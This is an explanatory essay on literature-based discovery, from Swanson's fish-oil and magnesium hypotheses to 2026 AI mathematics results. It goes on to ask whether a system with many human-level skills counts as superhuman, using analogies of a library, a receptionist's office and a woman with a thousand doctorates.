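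The inference justifies a trial but proves nothing by itself. Thick blood might be a side effect of Raynaud's instead of a cause, or fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter. Researchers at Albany Medical College ran the first trial and described it in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then timed how long blood kept flowing in a finger during exposure to cold. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease. In five of the 11 such patients who took fish oil, the cold no longer set off an attack at one of the later visits, compared with one of nine who took olive oil.

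Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, treated the trial as support for his method. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) later reviewed 20 randomised trials, including three on essential fatty acids, a group that includes those in fish oil. It found no significant differences for any nutritional supplement, and rated most of the trials as negative and poor in quality. Swanson's hypothesis was plausible and had not been published before, but it is doubtful whether fish oil is an effective treatment for Raynaud's.

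Swanson's second example was better supported. In 1988 he listed eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One was that magnesium can inhibit a wave of reduced activity in the brain's cortex that may play a part in migraine attacks. By 1996, more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in people with migraine or an improvement when they took supplements. Swanson and Smalheiser also hypothesized, from an indirect connection, that the painkiller indomethacin could worsen the thinking of patients with Alzheimer's disease, although some evidence suggested that it protects against the disease.

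### Choosing among thousands of connections

Accounts of how Swanson found the fish-oil connection disagree. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, he started from Raynaud's disease, came across the reports of thick blood, and then searched articles on the blood until he reached fish oil. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports that he did not work outward from the disease. The difference matters because checking a suspected connection is much easier than picking it out from all the other possible ones.

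The same paper measured how hard the second task is. Its software searched for substances, genes and diseases indirectly linked to Raynaud's and ranked them. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a statistical measure of their strength, so a doctor working down either list would have had to consider more than a thousand others first. Magnesium ranked higher in the list for migraine, at 166th and 458th by the same measures.

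The number of possible connections grows faster than the literature does. A thousand specialist literatures form 499,500 pairs, while two thousand form almost two million. Swanson and Smalheiser thought that this growth in unnoticed connections might matter more than the growing number of articles. Their program, Arrowsmith, compared the titles of articles in two literatures and listed the words they had in common, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. A person then had to decide which shared words indicated a real connection. That took "a high level of subject expertise", and Swanson and Smalheiser doubted that a computer could easily do it.

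Other researchers tried to automate more of it. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) found the fish-oil connection again by counting words and phrases in full database records instead of titles. But Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, points out that developers nearly always tested their systems by repeating Swanson's own discoveries, partly because there was no other agreed test. A program may find a known connection because its designer knew what it should find. Bekhuis suggested using other confirmed discoveries instead, and giving the program only articles published before each one.

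### Patel's question

Unlike Arrowsmith, language models seem to follow the meaning of an article as well as its vocabulary, and to know something about nearly every subject. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel therefore asked why they had not made discoveries like Swanson's. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* quotes him as saying that these systems had memorised almost the entire corpus of human knowledge without making one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

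Patel's comparison is hard to test, because nobody has ever had such a memory. Swanson may be the nearest case. He was a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, but he could search a database that held eight million records by 1996. In ten years he and Smalheiser found seven connections, so someone with access to wide knowledge can find them. But the two men searched deliberately and used software, whereas Patel imagined somebody simply noticing a connection. Patel also overstated how much models had memorised. Models are least reliable on facts that appear in few documents, and an overlooked connection probably depends on such facts more often than on famous ones.

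The economist Alex Tabarrok, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, said in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked about them. By February 2025 he was less sure. The hard part is thinking of the connection, and a user who asks whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's has already done that. If the user asks for new treatments for Raynaud's instead, the model has to find the connection, and it may well return the standard treatments.

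Early models also made too many mistakes for better questions to have helped much. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said that models were only just beginning to prove relatively simple theorems. He said they made "really dumb mistakes" and had little ability to correct their errors or carry out a long task, though he thought they might already be superhuman at writing a page without the letter E. Such a model could have suggested a promising connection and then failed to work out whether it held.

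### Frozen memory and daydreaming

The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, proposes two explanations. The first is that a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own work. Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knows of no such person who has made a major discovery. The second is that people keep thinking when they have no task, while a model computes only when somebody prompts it. A pun or the answer to an old problem can come to a person in the middle of something unrelated.

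Gwern suggests that the brain may be constantly trying out pairs of memories in the background, and describes how a language model could do the same:

1. A program picks two facts or ideas at random from a large store.
2. The model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a hypothesis or a research question.
3. A second prompt has a model act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
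4. The program adds the best results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with something else.

The last step lets the loop build combinations of three or more ideas while considering only two at a time. The scheme relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, just as laughing at a pun is easier than inventing one.

Nearly all the pairs would be useless, so finding the useful ones would take a lot of computation. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens about each, it would produce 500 trillion tokens, more than 30 times the size of a 15-trillion-token training corpus. The loop would only sample from the pairs, and Gwern very roughly estimates that daydreaming would use at most 20 times as much computation as ordinary work. Few users would pay for that much computation to get an occasional insight, but Gwern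 expects that companies might, and then use the results to train cheaper models.

A more selective search would take much less computation. The articles on fish oil and on Raynaud's both mention the thickness of blood, so a program that only combined facts with a term in common would reach the pair far sooner than one that drew at random. Gwern worries that the most valuable connections may be between ideas with nothing obvious in common, which such a program would never try. The critic could also be a weak point, because a model can judge whether a medical hypothesis is coherent but can't tell from the text whether the treatment works.

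Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos explaining mathematics, suggested a related explanation when he talked to Patel in June 2026. A model answering a question in one field draws on what usually follows in that field. A useful idea from another field is an unlikely continuation, and he wondered what in the training would make a model more likely to produce it. His explanation fits with training that rewards accurate prediction, since a corpus contains few passages that combine any particular pair of distant fields.

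Repeated attempts can make up for a low probability. Suppose a model that is working on a problem brings in the right idea from another field once in 10,000 attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly miss it, but the chance that 10,000 independent attempts include it at least once is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

With 30,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. The attempts are only useful if something can pick out the successful one, which a proof-checking program can often do in mathematics.

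### Good students and new questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) that the problem was what developers train and test models to do. Wolf had been an excellent student and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He could predict what examiners would ask, but struggled to question what he had learned. He described models as the same kind of very obedient student. He wrote that they had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and were mostly filling in gaps between things people already knew.

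Wolf wanted models that would challenge what everyone believes, as Copernicus did about the motion of the Earth. He expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' before long, but he would not count that as a breakthrough of this kind. His standard in mathematics was connecting unrelated fields in a way that opens up a new area of research. He did not count move 37, a famous and surprising move by an AI system in the board game Go, as a breakthrough either. He told Fortune (2025) that mastering the rules of Go is impressive, but inventing such a game is the greater challenge.

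The line between filling a gap and making a breakthrough is less clear than Wolf's examples suggest. One of them is CRISPR, which biologists had studied as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Their proposal connected one known subject with the needs of another, and broad knowledge could plausibly help someone make such a connection. If every new combination of known ideas counts as filling a gap, very little science counts as a breakthrough, and a critic can classify any success as gap-filling afterwards. The claim would be easier to test if it included examples of problems that models will fail to solve.

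Patel went further in his conversation with Sanderson, suggesting that many of the greatest breakthroughs may be connections. His example was general relativity, which brought together special relativity and the geometry of curved spaces. But the example also shows the limits of this idea. Several mathematicians knew that geometry well, but a person could have mastered both subjects without suspecting that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

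### New proofs in 2026

Progress in mathematics soon made much of this discussion out of date. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that deep conjectures were still out of reach for a completely autonomous AI. By the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, which Quanta Magazine covered in *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), AI systems were producing proofs, finding connections between distant fields and, in a few cases, solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

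Sanderson's main example of a connection is the solution to problem 1196 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {3, 6, 10} isn't, because 3 divides 6. According to Sanderson, the AI's idea was to study such sets with a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position, and to define the chain using the von Mangoldt function from number theory. He thought a mathematician who knew the area could work out the rest after hearing the idea in a sentence.

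A simple version shows how the two fit together. The von Mangoldt function assigns log 2 to the numbers 2, 4, 8 and so on, log 3 to the powers of 3, and likewise for every other prime. All remaining numbers get zero. For any whole number, the values for its divisors add up to the number's own logarithm. With 12, the divisors that count are 2, 4 and 3, and

log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12

Dividing both sides by log 12 turns the three values into probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. A random process can use these to choose a divisor, divide 12 by it, and do the same with each result until it reaches 1. One path goes from 12 to 6 to 2 to 1. Each number on a path divides all the earlier ones, so no path can contain two members of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. This is only a sketch of the method, which turns a question about division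 into one about probability, where mathematicians have other tools.

Patel brought up a second result, an AI-made counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, also by Erdős, is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Patel said the model had used known mathematical concepts and proved new relationships between them, and that mathematicians could follow its reasoning. Neither he nor Sanderson is a research mathematician, so their descriptions are weaker evidence than a specialist's account of which step was decisive.

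On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Knowing how many problems the model tried helps guard against selection bias in reports of AI discoveries, which the mathematician Terence Tao had discussed with Patel in March. But these counts don't show how many of the solutions needed knowledge of more than one field.

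In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The result implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

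These results weaken Gwern's two explanations. A model that answers a single prompt cannot learn from months of experience or daydream between tasks, so neither is necessary for a new proof. The results give some support to Tabarrok's remark about asking, since most of OpenAI's prompts apparently involved no elaborate guidance. But the model was new, and nothing suggests that the models of 2023 could have done the same with the same prompts. Somebody had also chosen all 4,000 problems in advance, whereas Swanson had to find a question as well as an answer, which is closer to what Patel and Wolf were asking for.

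### How much of this is due to breadth

Sanderson described three ways an AI system might settle a famous conjecture. It might connect two existing fields, as with problem 1196. It might build a new theory. Or it might produce a chain of reasoning thousands of pages long with no new concepts in it. Knowing many fields is clearly useful for the first, but persistence and accuracy within one field might be enough for the third.

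His example of building a theory is Évariste Galois's work on equations in the early nineteenth century. Niels Henrik Abel had already proved that no formula using roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Galois looked at the symmetries among an equation's solutions, an approach that Joseph-Louis Lagrange had begun to suspect was right. Galois took the decisive step by developing a new concept within algebra, since there was no ready-made method to borrow from elsewhere. Mathematicians took decades to see its value. Galois died in 1832, and Joseph Liouville did not publish the papers he left until 1846. Camille Jordan's treatise, which turned the ideas into something like modern group theory, appeared in 1870.

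Sanderson pointed out that training would have trouble rewarding work like Galois's, which didn't solve a clearly stated problem that others had failed to solve. He suggested that a reward might consider how few and simple the concepts in a proof are, but did not think this would be easy. Connections between fields can be hard to score too. Many mathematicians work on the Langlands program, a broad search for links between distant parts of mathematics, often before anyone knows what problems the links will solve. Sanderson expects connections to be AI's most useful contribution over the next five years, with people still deciding which ones are worth having.

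Even for problem 1196, breadth can't be the whole explanation. Markov chains and the von Mangoldt function are both textbook subjects, and models had been trained on texts about them for years before one combined them. The models of 2023 already had broader knowledge than any person. Since then, networks have improved, developers have trained them much more heavily on problems with checkable answers, and systems can now work on a problem for hours or days. Some mixture of these changes probably let models turn knowledge they already had into proofs. The results are therefore poor evidence of what a base model could discover, though training on prediction may well have supplied most of the facts and methods that later training taught the models to use.

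A more direct test would remove one of the fields from the training data. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one without any text on Markov chains, and give both the same later training and the same time to work on problem 1196. If only the model with the full corpus solved it, breadth would have made the difference. The other model might also solve it, by finding a different proof or reinventing the missing method.

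Outside mathematics, a wide search may produce many more hypotheses than anyone can check. A computer can often verify a proof within hours, so a system can make thousands of failed attempts, and developers can use the successes for training. Medical hypotheses take longer to check because they have to be tested on patients. Swanson's idea about fish oil reached its first clinical trial in about two years. More than 20 years after he published it, the review of alternative treatments for Raynaud's still found most of the evidence inconclusive.

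## Whether many human-level skills amount to superhuman cognition

Suppose a predictor had every specialist's skills, each at the specialist's own level, and no abilities beyond those that people have. Some people would call it superhuman because nobody has so many skills, while others would call it a large collection of ordinary skills. Three imaginary systems with access to the same knowledge help show what the two sides disagree about.

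### A library, a receptionist and a thousand doctorates

A museum curator is worried about a medieval manuscript because the copper in its green pigment is eating through the parchment. He plans to send it to a workshop abroad and asks how to stop the damage. He doesn't ask about the law, although he may need an export licence.

The curator could go to a library that holds every field's written knowledge. It has books on copper pigments and export licences, but he has to find the right pages, understand them and realise that export licences matter. The people who wrote the books did some of the thinking, and he has to do the rest. The amount of knowledge on the shelves is superhuman, but large libraries have been superhuman in that sense for centuries.

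In *AGI as Second Being*, Wang and Ji (2025) imagine a more powerful version, the Oracle of the Library. The library contains every possible book, including nonsense, and a machine instantly retrieves the one with the right answer. They don't consider the machine intelligent, because it finds answers and never creates any. But a library of every possible 1,000-bit answer contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so picking out the right one takes 1,000 bits of information, as much as writing it from scratch. A machine that always chose correctly would have to know or work out as much as a good author.

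The curator could instead call an office where a receptionist passes each question to one of a thousand specialists and returns the answer. A conservator gives the curator excellent advice about the pigment but may not think of the licence. The specialists do nearly all the thinking, and the receptionist only needs to know enough to choose among them. Like a university, the office can answer more questions than any one person without employing anyone superhuman.

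Finally, he could ask a woman with a thousand doctorates, who does all the thinking herself. She can give the same advice as the conservator, and she would probably think of the licence too, because she knows the law on taking manuscripts abroad. At ten years per doctorate, one after another, her studies would have taken 10,000 years. Most people would readily call her superhuman, although the best conservator might still know more about pigments than she does.

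### Which one a predictor resembles

A predictor can't work just by looking up stored answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews what researchers have found inside networks instead of stored answers.

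In one experiment, a small network learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle and add the angles. A training penalty on large parameters, which favours simple solutions, gradually removed the memorised answers.

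Another network was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no access to the board or the rules. The researchers left every game that followed a certain opening, about a quarter of the possible games, out of the training data, and the network still predicted legal moves in them. It had learned to track which discs were on which squares. When the researchers altered this internal record, the network predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

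Full-sized language models seem to contain something like a library of memorized text and facts. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parameters that mattered for only a few inputs and kept those that mattered for many. The models became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but they mostly kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage they were given.

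The receptionist's office is a closer match in some ways. Mixture-of-experts models have a router, though their sub-networks rarely correspond to human fields of expertise. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a "gigantic committee" whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work separately. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the total at about 92, while others computed that it ended in 95 and that its last digit was 5. These mechanisms are much smaller than specialists, and many contribute to a single answer, whereas the receptionist chooses one specialist for each question.

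Other findings make the model look more like one mind. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies returned to the bridge in every conversation, and a question about its physical form produced the answer that it was the bridge. In an office of specialists, tampering with the bridge specialist would not change the tax advice. The experiment shows that one piece of knowledge can influence a model's answers on every subject, but it does not show how often this happens in normal use.

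A better test would be to correct a fact in one field and see whether the model's advice changes in another. Suppose researchers trained a model on new chemistry papers showing that a common treatment makes copper pigments worse, then asked it how to care for a manuscript. In the office of specialists, the chemist would learn about the danger but the conservator might go on recommending the treatment, while the woman with doctorates in both fields would change her advice. Experiments on combining facts have given mixed results. Researchers could also ask questions that mention only one field, as the curator's did, and count how often a model raises a problem from another.

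On present evidence, a large predictor is closer to the woman than to the library, but its knowledge of different fields is probably less well connected than hers. It also lacks her single view of what the treatment does, because a base model has to be able to continue a text by someone who believes the opposite.

### The case for "only a collection"

Putting many human-level skills in one system could create something new, even though each skill is one that some person already has. Writing a novel is hard, even though every word in it is in the dictionary. A critic who disagrees needs a reason to think that intelligence is more than a large stock of skills.

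According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, instead of how well it performs particular tasks. If two people reach the same chess rating, one after a year of practice and the other after ten, they have the same skill, but the first acquired it more efficiently. By this standard, knowing that a system has a thousand specialists' skills tells us little about its intelligence unless we also know how much training it needed to acquire them.

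Large networks need an enormous amount of text to learn. A person would need 130,000 years to read a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Divided among a thousand doctorates, that is 130 years each, compared with about ten for a human student. The comparison is a little unfair, since students also learn from teachers and laboratories, but the network is clearly the less efficient learner during training.

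A trained model can also pick up a skill while it works on a problem, and Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test this. Each of the original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games with no stated rules or goals.

Models now do very well on these tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. This harness lets the model keep notes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, also with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

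It is therefore no longer plausible that models can only repeat skills they acquired in training, but how far the new ability extends is less clear. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize as reporting that the model did better than people on 96% of the levels. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, was impressed but objected that the result doesn't prove general intelligence and that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that has worked out a puzzle's rule can also use it in closely related tasks.

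By the next session, a model has also lost what it learned this way, as Terence Tao told Patel in March 2026. All of these results come from released models, not base models.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished two kinds of human intelligence. Crystallized intelligence is the use of learned knowledge and practised skills, such as defining a rare word. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without much help from earlier learning, such as finding the next shape in an unfamiliar pattern. Breadth of expertise is almost entirely crystallized, so it represents only one side of intelligence, but this doesn't show that broad systems lack fluid intelligence. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two ARC tests as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", and systems now score highly on both.

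Beckmann and Queloz apply the distinction to understanding. The network that learned clock addition found a general method, but the method stopped changing when training ended, so they call its understanding crystallized. Fluid understanding would mean discovering a new principle while working on a new problem. They thought language models were much worse at that, although the evidence they cite is older than the recent ARC scores. They also argue that crystallized understanding is real understanding, because a network that has learned how to add is doing more than recalling memorized sums. Similarly, a retired judge who is slow at pattern puzzles may understand the law better than people who solve them quickly.

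Wang and Ji go further and argue that breadth without depth is not intelligence. By depth they mean the ability to generate new concepts, reconcile conflicting ideas by giving reasons, and keep a continuous identity over time, rather than a high level of skill in one field. One of their examples is a student who has memorised a textbook but fails when a question changes slightly. Another is a child who invents a new rule for a ball game, gets the other children to accept it and keeps the game going as the rules develop. In their view, language models mostly recombine old material, imitate the form of reasoning and contradict themselves without being able to explain why.

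People often fail to meet these conditions too. Wang and Ji's examples of new concepts include Newton's force and Einstein's curved spacetime, and very few people with doctorates have produced anything comparable. Someone with severe amnesia can't explain how their views have changed, but may still solve a difficult equation, and we would call that intelligent. The complaint that models only imitate reasoning is also much weaker now that they write original proofs that a computer can check line by line.

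Wang and Ji suggest practical tests, such as asking a system to reconcile contradictory evidence or to justify a change of position in a long conversation. A broad system that failed them would lack something important, and users would have good reason to trust it less. Concluding that it also lacks intelligence would require accepting their definition of intelligence.

### The case for "superhuman"

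The woman with a thousand doctorates must learn astonishingly fast to have earned them in a normal lifetime, so we would admire her ability to learn as well as her knowledge. A network's skills don't show that it learns quickly, because it acquired them from far more reading than any student does. This difference may justify calling her superhuman but not a machine with the same skills, even though that seems inconsistent.

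A superhuman range of skills doesn't require superhuman speed of learning. Suppose a person learned at an ordinary speed but lived for 10,000 years and kept all her skills in practice. She could advise a surgeon in the morning and a shipping court in the afternoon, which nobody else could do, even though she learned no faster than an ordinary student. In the same way, a predictor could be superhuman in its range of abilities and worse than an average student at acquiring them.

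Recognising which expertise a text needs is also a skill, and a predictor uses it all the time. Much of it is easy, though, and receptionists direct people to the right specialist without having a doctorate. Choosing one of a thousand specialists takes only about 10 bits of information, and a single technical term can supply most of them.

The curator's question is harder because he asks about conservation but has overlooked a legal problem. To spot it, a receptionist would have to know something about export law, and to spot every problem of this kind, they would have to know something about everything. The difficult part of this skill therefore depends on breadth, which some people have to a degree. In his conversation with Patel, Tao mentioned Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one thing very well, and foxes, who know a little about everything. Tao thinks of himself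 as a fox and often works with hedgehogs.

A single mind can also notice connections between facts from different fields, whereas two specialists will combine their knowledge only after somebody realises that they have something to discuss. However, a network can hold two facts without connecting them, as many of the experiments on combining knowledge found.

Skills and knowledge can also interfere with each other. In logic tests described by Beckmann and Queloz, a model had a mechanism that correctly handled the form of an argument, but its knowledge of the subject could override the result. It was less likely to accept a valid argument that began with "all apples are vegetations" than one that began with "all apples are edible fruits". People make the same kind of mistake. A system that knows a thousand fields has many more chances to make useful connections than a specialist does, but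 it also has more irrelevant knowledge that can get in the way.

Patel gave Tao another reason to think that breadth matters. Once an AI system can solve problems of a certain difficulty, people can run it on every such problem at once, but they can't make a million copies of a mathematician. Patel concluded that even human-level AI would be broader and more powerful than human-level people. This is a good reason to expect large effects from broad AI, but a weaker reason to call its thinking superhuman, because a million copies of an ordinary mathematician would also solve many problems even if no copy was brilliant.

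### What Klowden and Tao wrote

Tao agreed with Patel and said of AI systems, "They excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth, human experts at least." He imagined broad, moderately competent AI systems making all the easy observations in a new field, and human experts then working on the hard parts.

The paper that Tao published with Tanya Klowden in the same month never ranks AI ahead on breadth or people ahead on depth, though some accounts attribute this ranking to it. Blockchain.News' *Copernican View of Intelligence* (2026), relying on a social media post, describes the ranking as the paper's main idea. The confusion is understandable, since Tao also told Patel that we are going through a "cognitive version of the Copernican revolution".

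The paper's Copernican view is about the status of human intelligence. People once thought the Earth was the fixed centre of the universe, then learned that it is one planet among many. Klowden and Tao suggest that we have treated human intelligence as a similar centre and are now discovering or creating other "planets" of intelligence. They propose putting human and artificial intelligence in the same category, with many differences and complementary strengths, instead of arguing about which belongs at the centre. People can still care most about human thought, just as they care most about the Earth. Mao, Bianchi and colleagues make a similar comparison, counting AI as the fourth such change in how people see themselves, after those they associate with Copernicus, Darwin and Freud.

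Klowden and Tao present their view as an alternative to three others, which they find too extreme. The first is that mathematics and art are purely technical work, so it makes no difference who or what does it. The second is that human thought has a special quality no machine can ever have, however well it performs. The third is that AI will make human thinking pointless. They use chess as a counterexample. No grandmaster has been able to beat the best programs for decades, but people still enjoy the game and use the programs to improve.

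This view gives little support to either side of the dispute. It rejects the idea that only human thinking counts, but it also discourages ranking human and artificial minds on one scale. The paper describes AI as uneven, with superhuman performance at some tasks and elementary mistakes at others, such as claiming that all odd numbers are prime. But a system can be uneven in this way within a single field.

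Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture he gave in July, doesn't make the ranking either. He deliberately sets aside the question of what AI can do, assumes that it will soon handle a reasonable share of research mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want from their work. Tao argues that solving a problem is only the first of five stages, after which mathematicians have to check the solution, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work and include it in the standard theory.

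The only result on ability he discusses comes from the First Proof project, whose organisers gave four AI systems ten research problems from a wide range of fields. The mathematicians who contributed the problems had solved them but never posted the solutions online. Expert referees passed at least one system's answer on seven of the ten problems. Few mathematicians could do as well across so many fields, but some specialist had already solved each problem. The result shows the combination of great breadth and human-level skill that the dispute is about.

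Tao's remark to Patel about depth may already be out of date in mathematics. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the Fields Medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin reported in August that the best models surpassed him at some tasks. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October addressed open problems in all fields of mathematics. Tao himself wrote in a November 2025 post that intelligence is "too high-dimensional" for any simple summary to be perfectly accurate.

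### Words and facts

If two people expect the same result from every possible experiment and still disagree, they disagree about words. One such disagreement is whether to call a system superhuman if it matches every specialist but surpasses none. Another is whether skills that no longer change can count as intelligence.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) explains why people are unlikely to agree on what "general intelligence" and "human-level" mean. It describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, so any single score depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each gets. "Human-level" is just as vague, and people have changed what they mean by it as AI has improved. For example, mastering chess seemed to require great intelligence until computers did it.

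A dispute over words can still have practical consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion in OpenAI to support work on artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a very broad system with ordinary skills meets the definition depends on which humans it has to outperform.

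The factual disputes are about how the skills work together. Someone who thinks of a predictor as the receptionist's office expects few warnings about export licences, and expects a correction in chemistry to leave the advice on manuscripts unchanged. Someone who thinks of it as the woman with the doctorates expects the opposite. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so neither a silly mistake nor an excellent score on one kind of test shows whether a system has general ability.

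It is also an open question whether breadth helps a system learn. Researchers could leave a whole field out of the corpus, give the trained model an introductory textbook on it, and compare its progress with that of a model trained on the same amount of text from fewer fields. If the broader model learned faster, its collection of skills would have made it more intelligent by Chollet's own definition.
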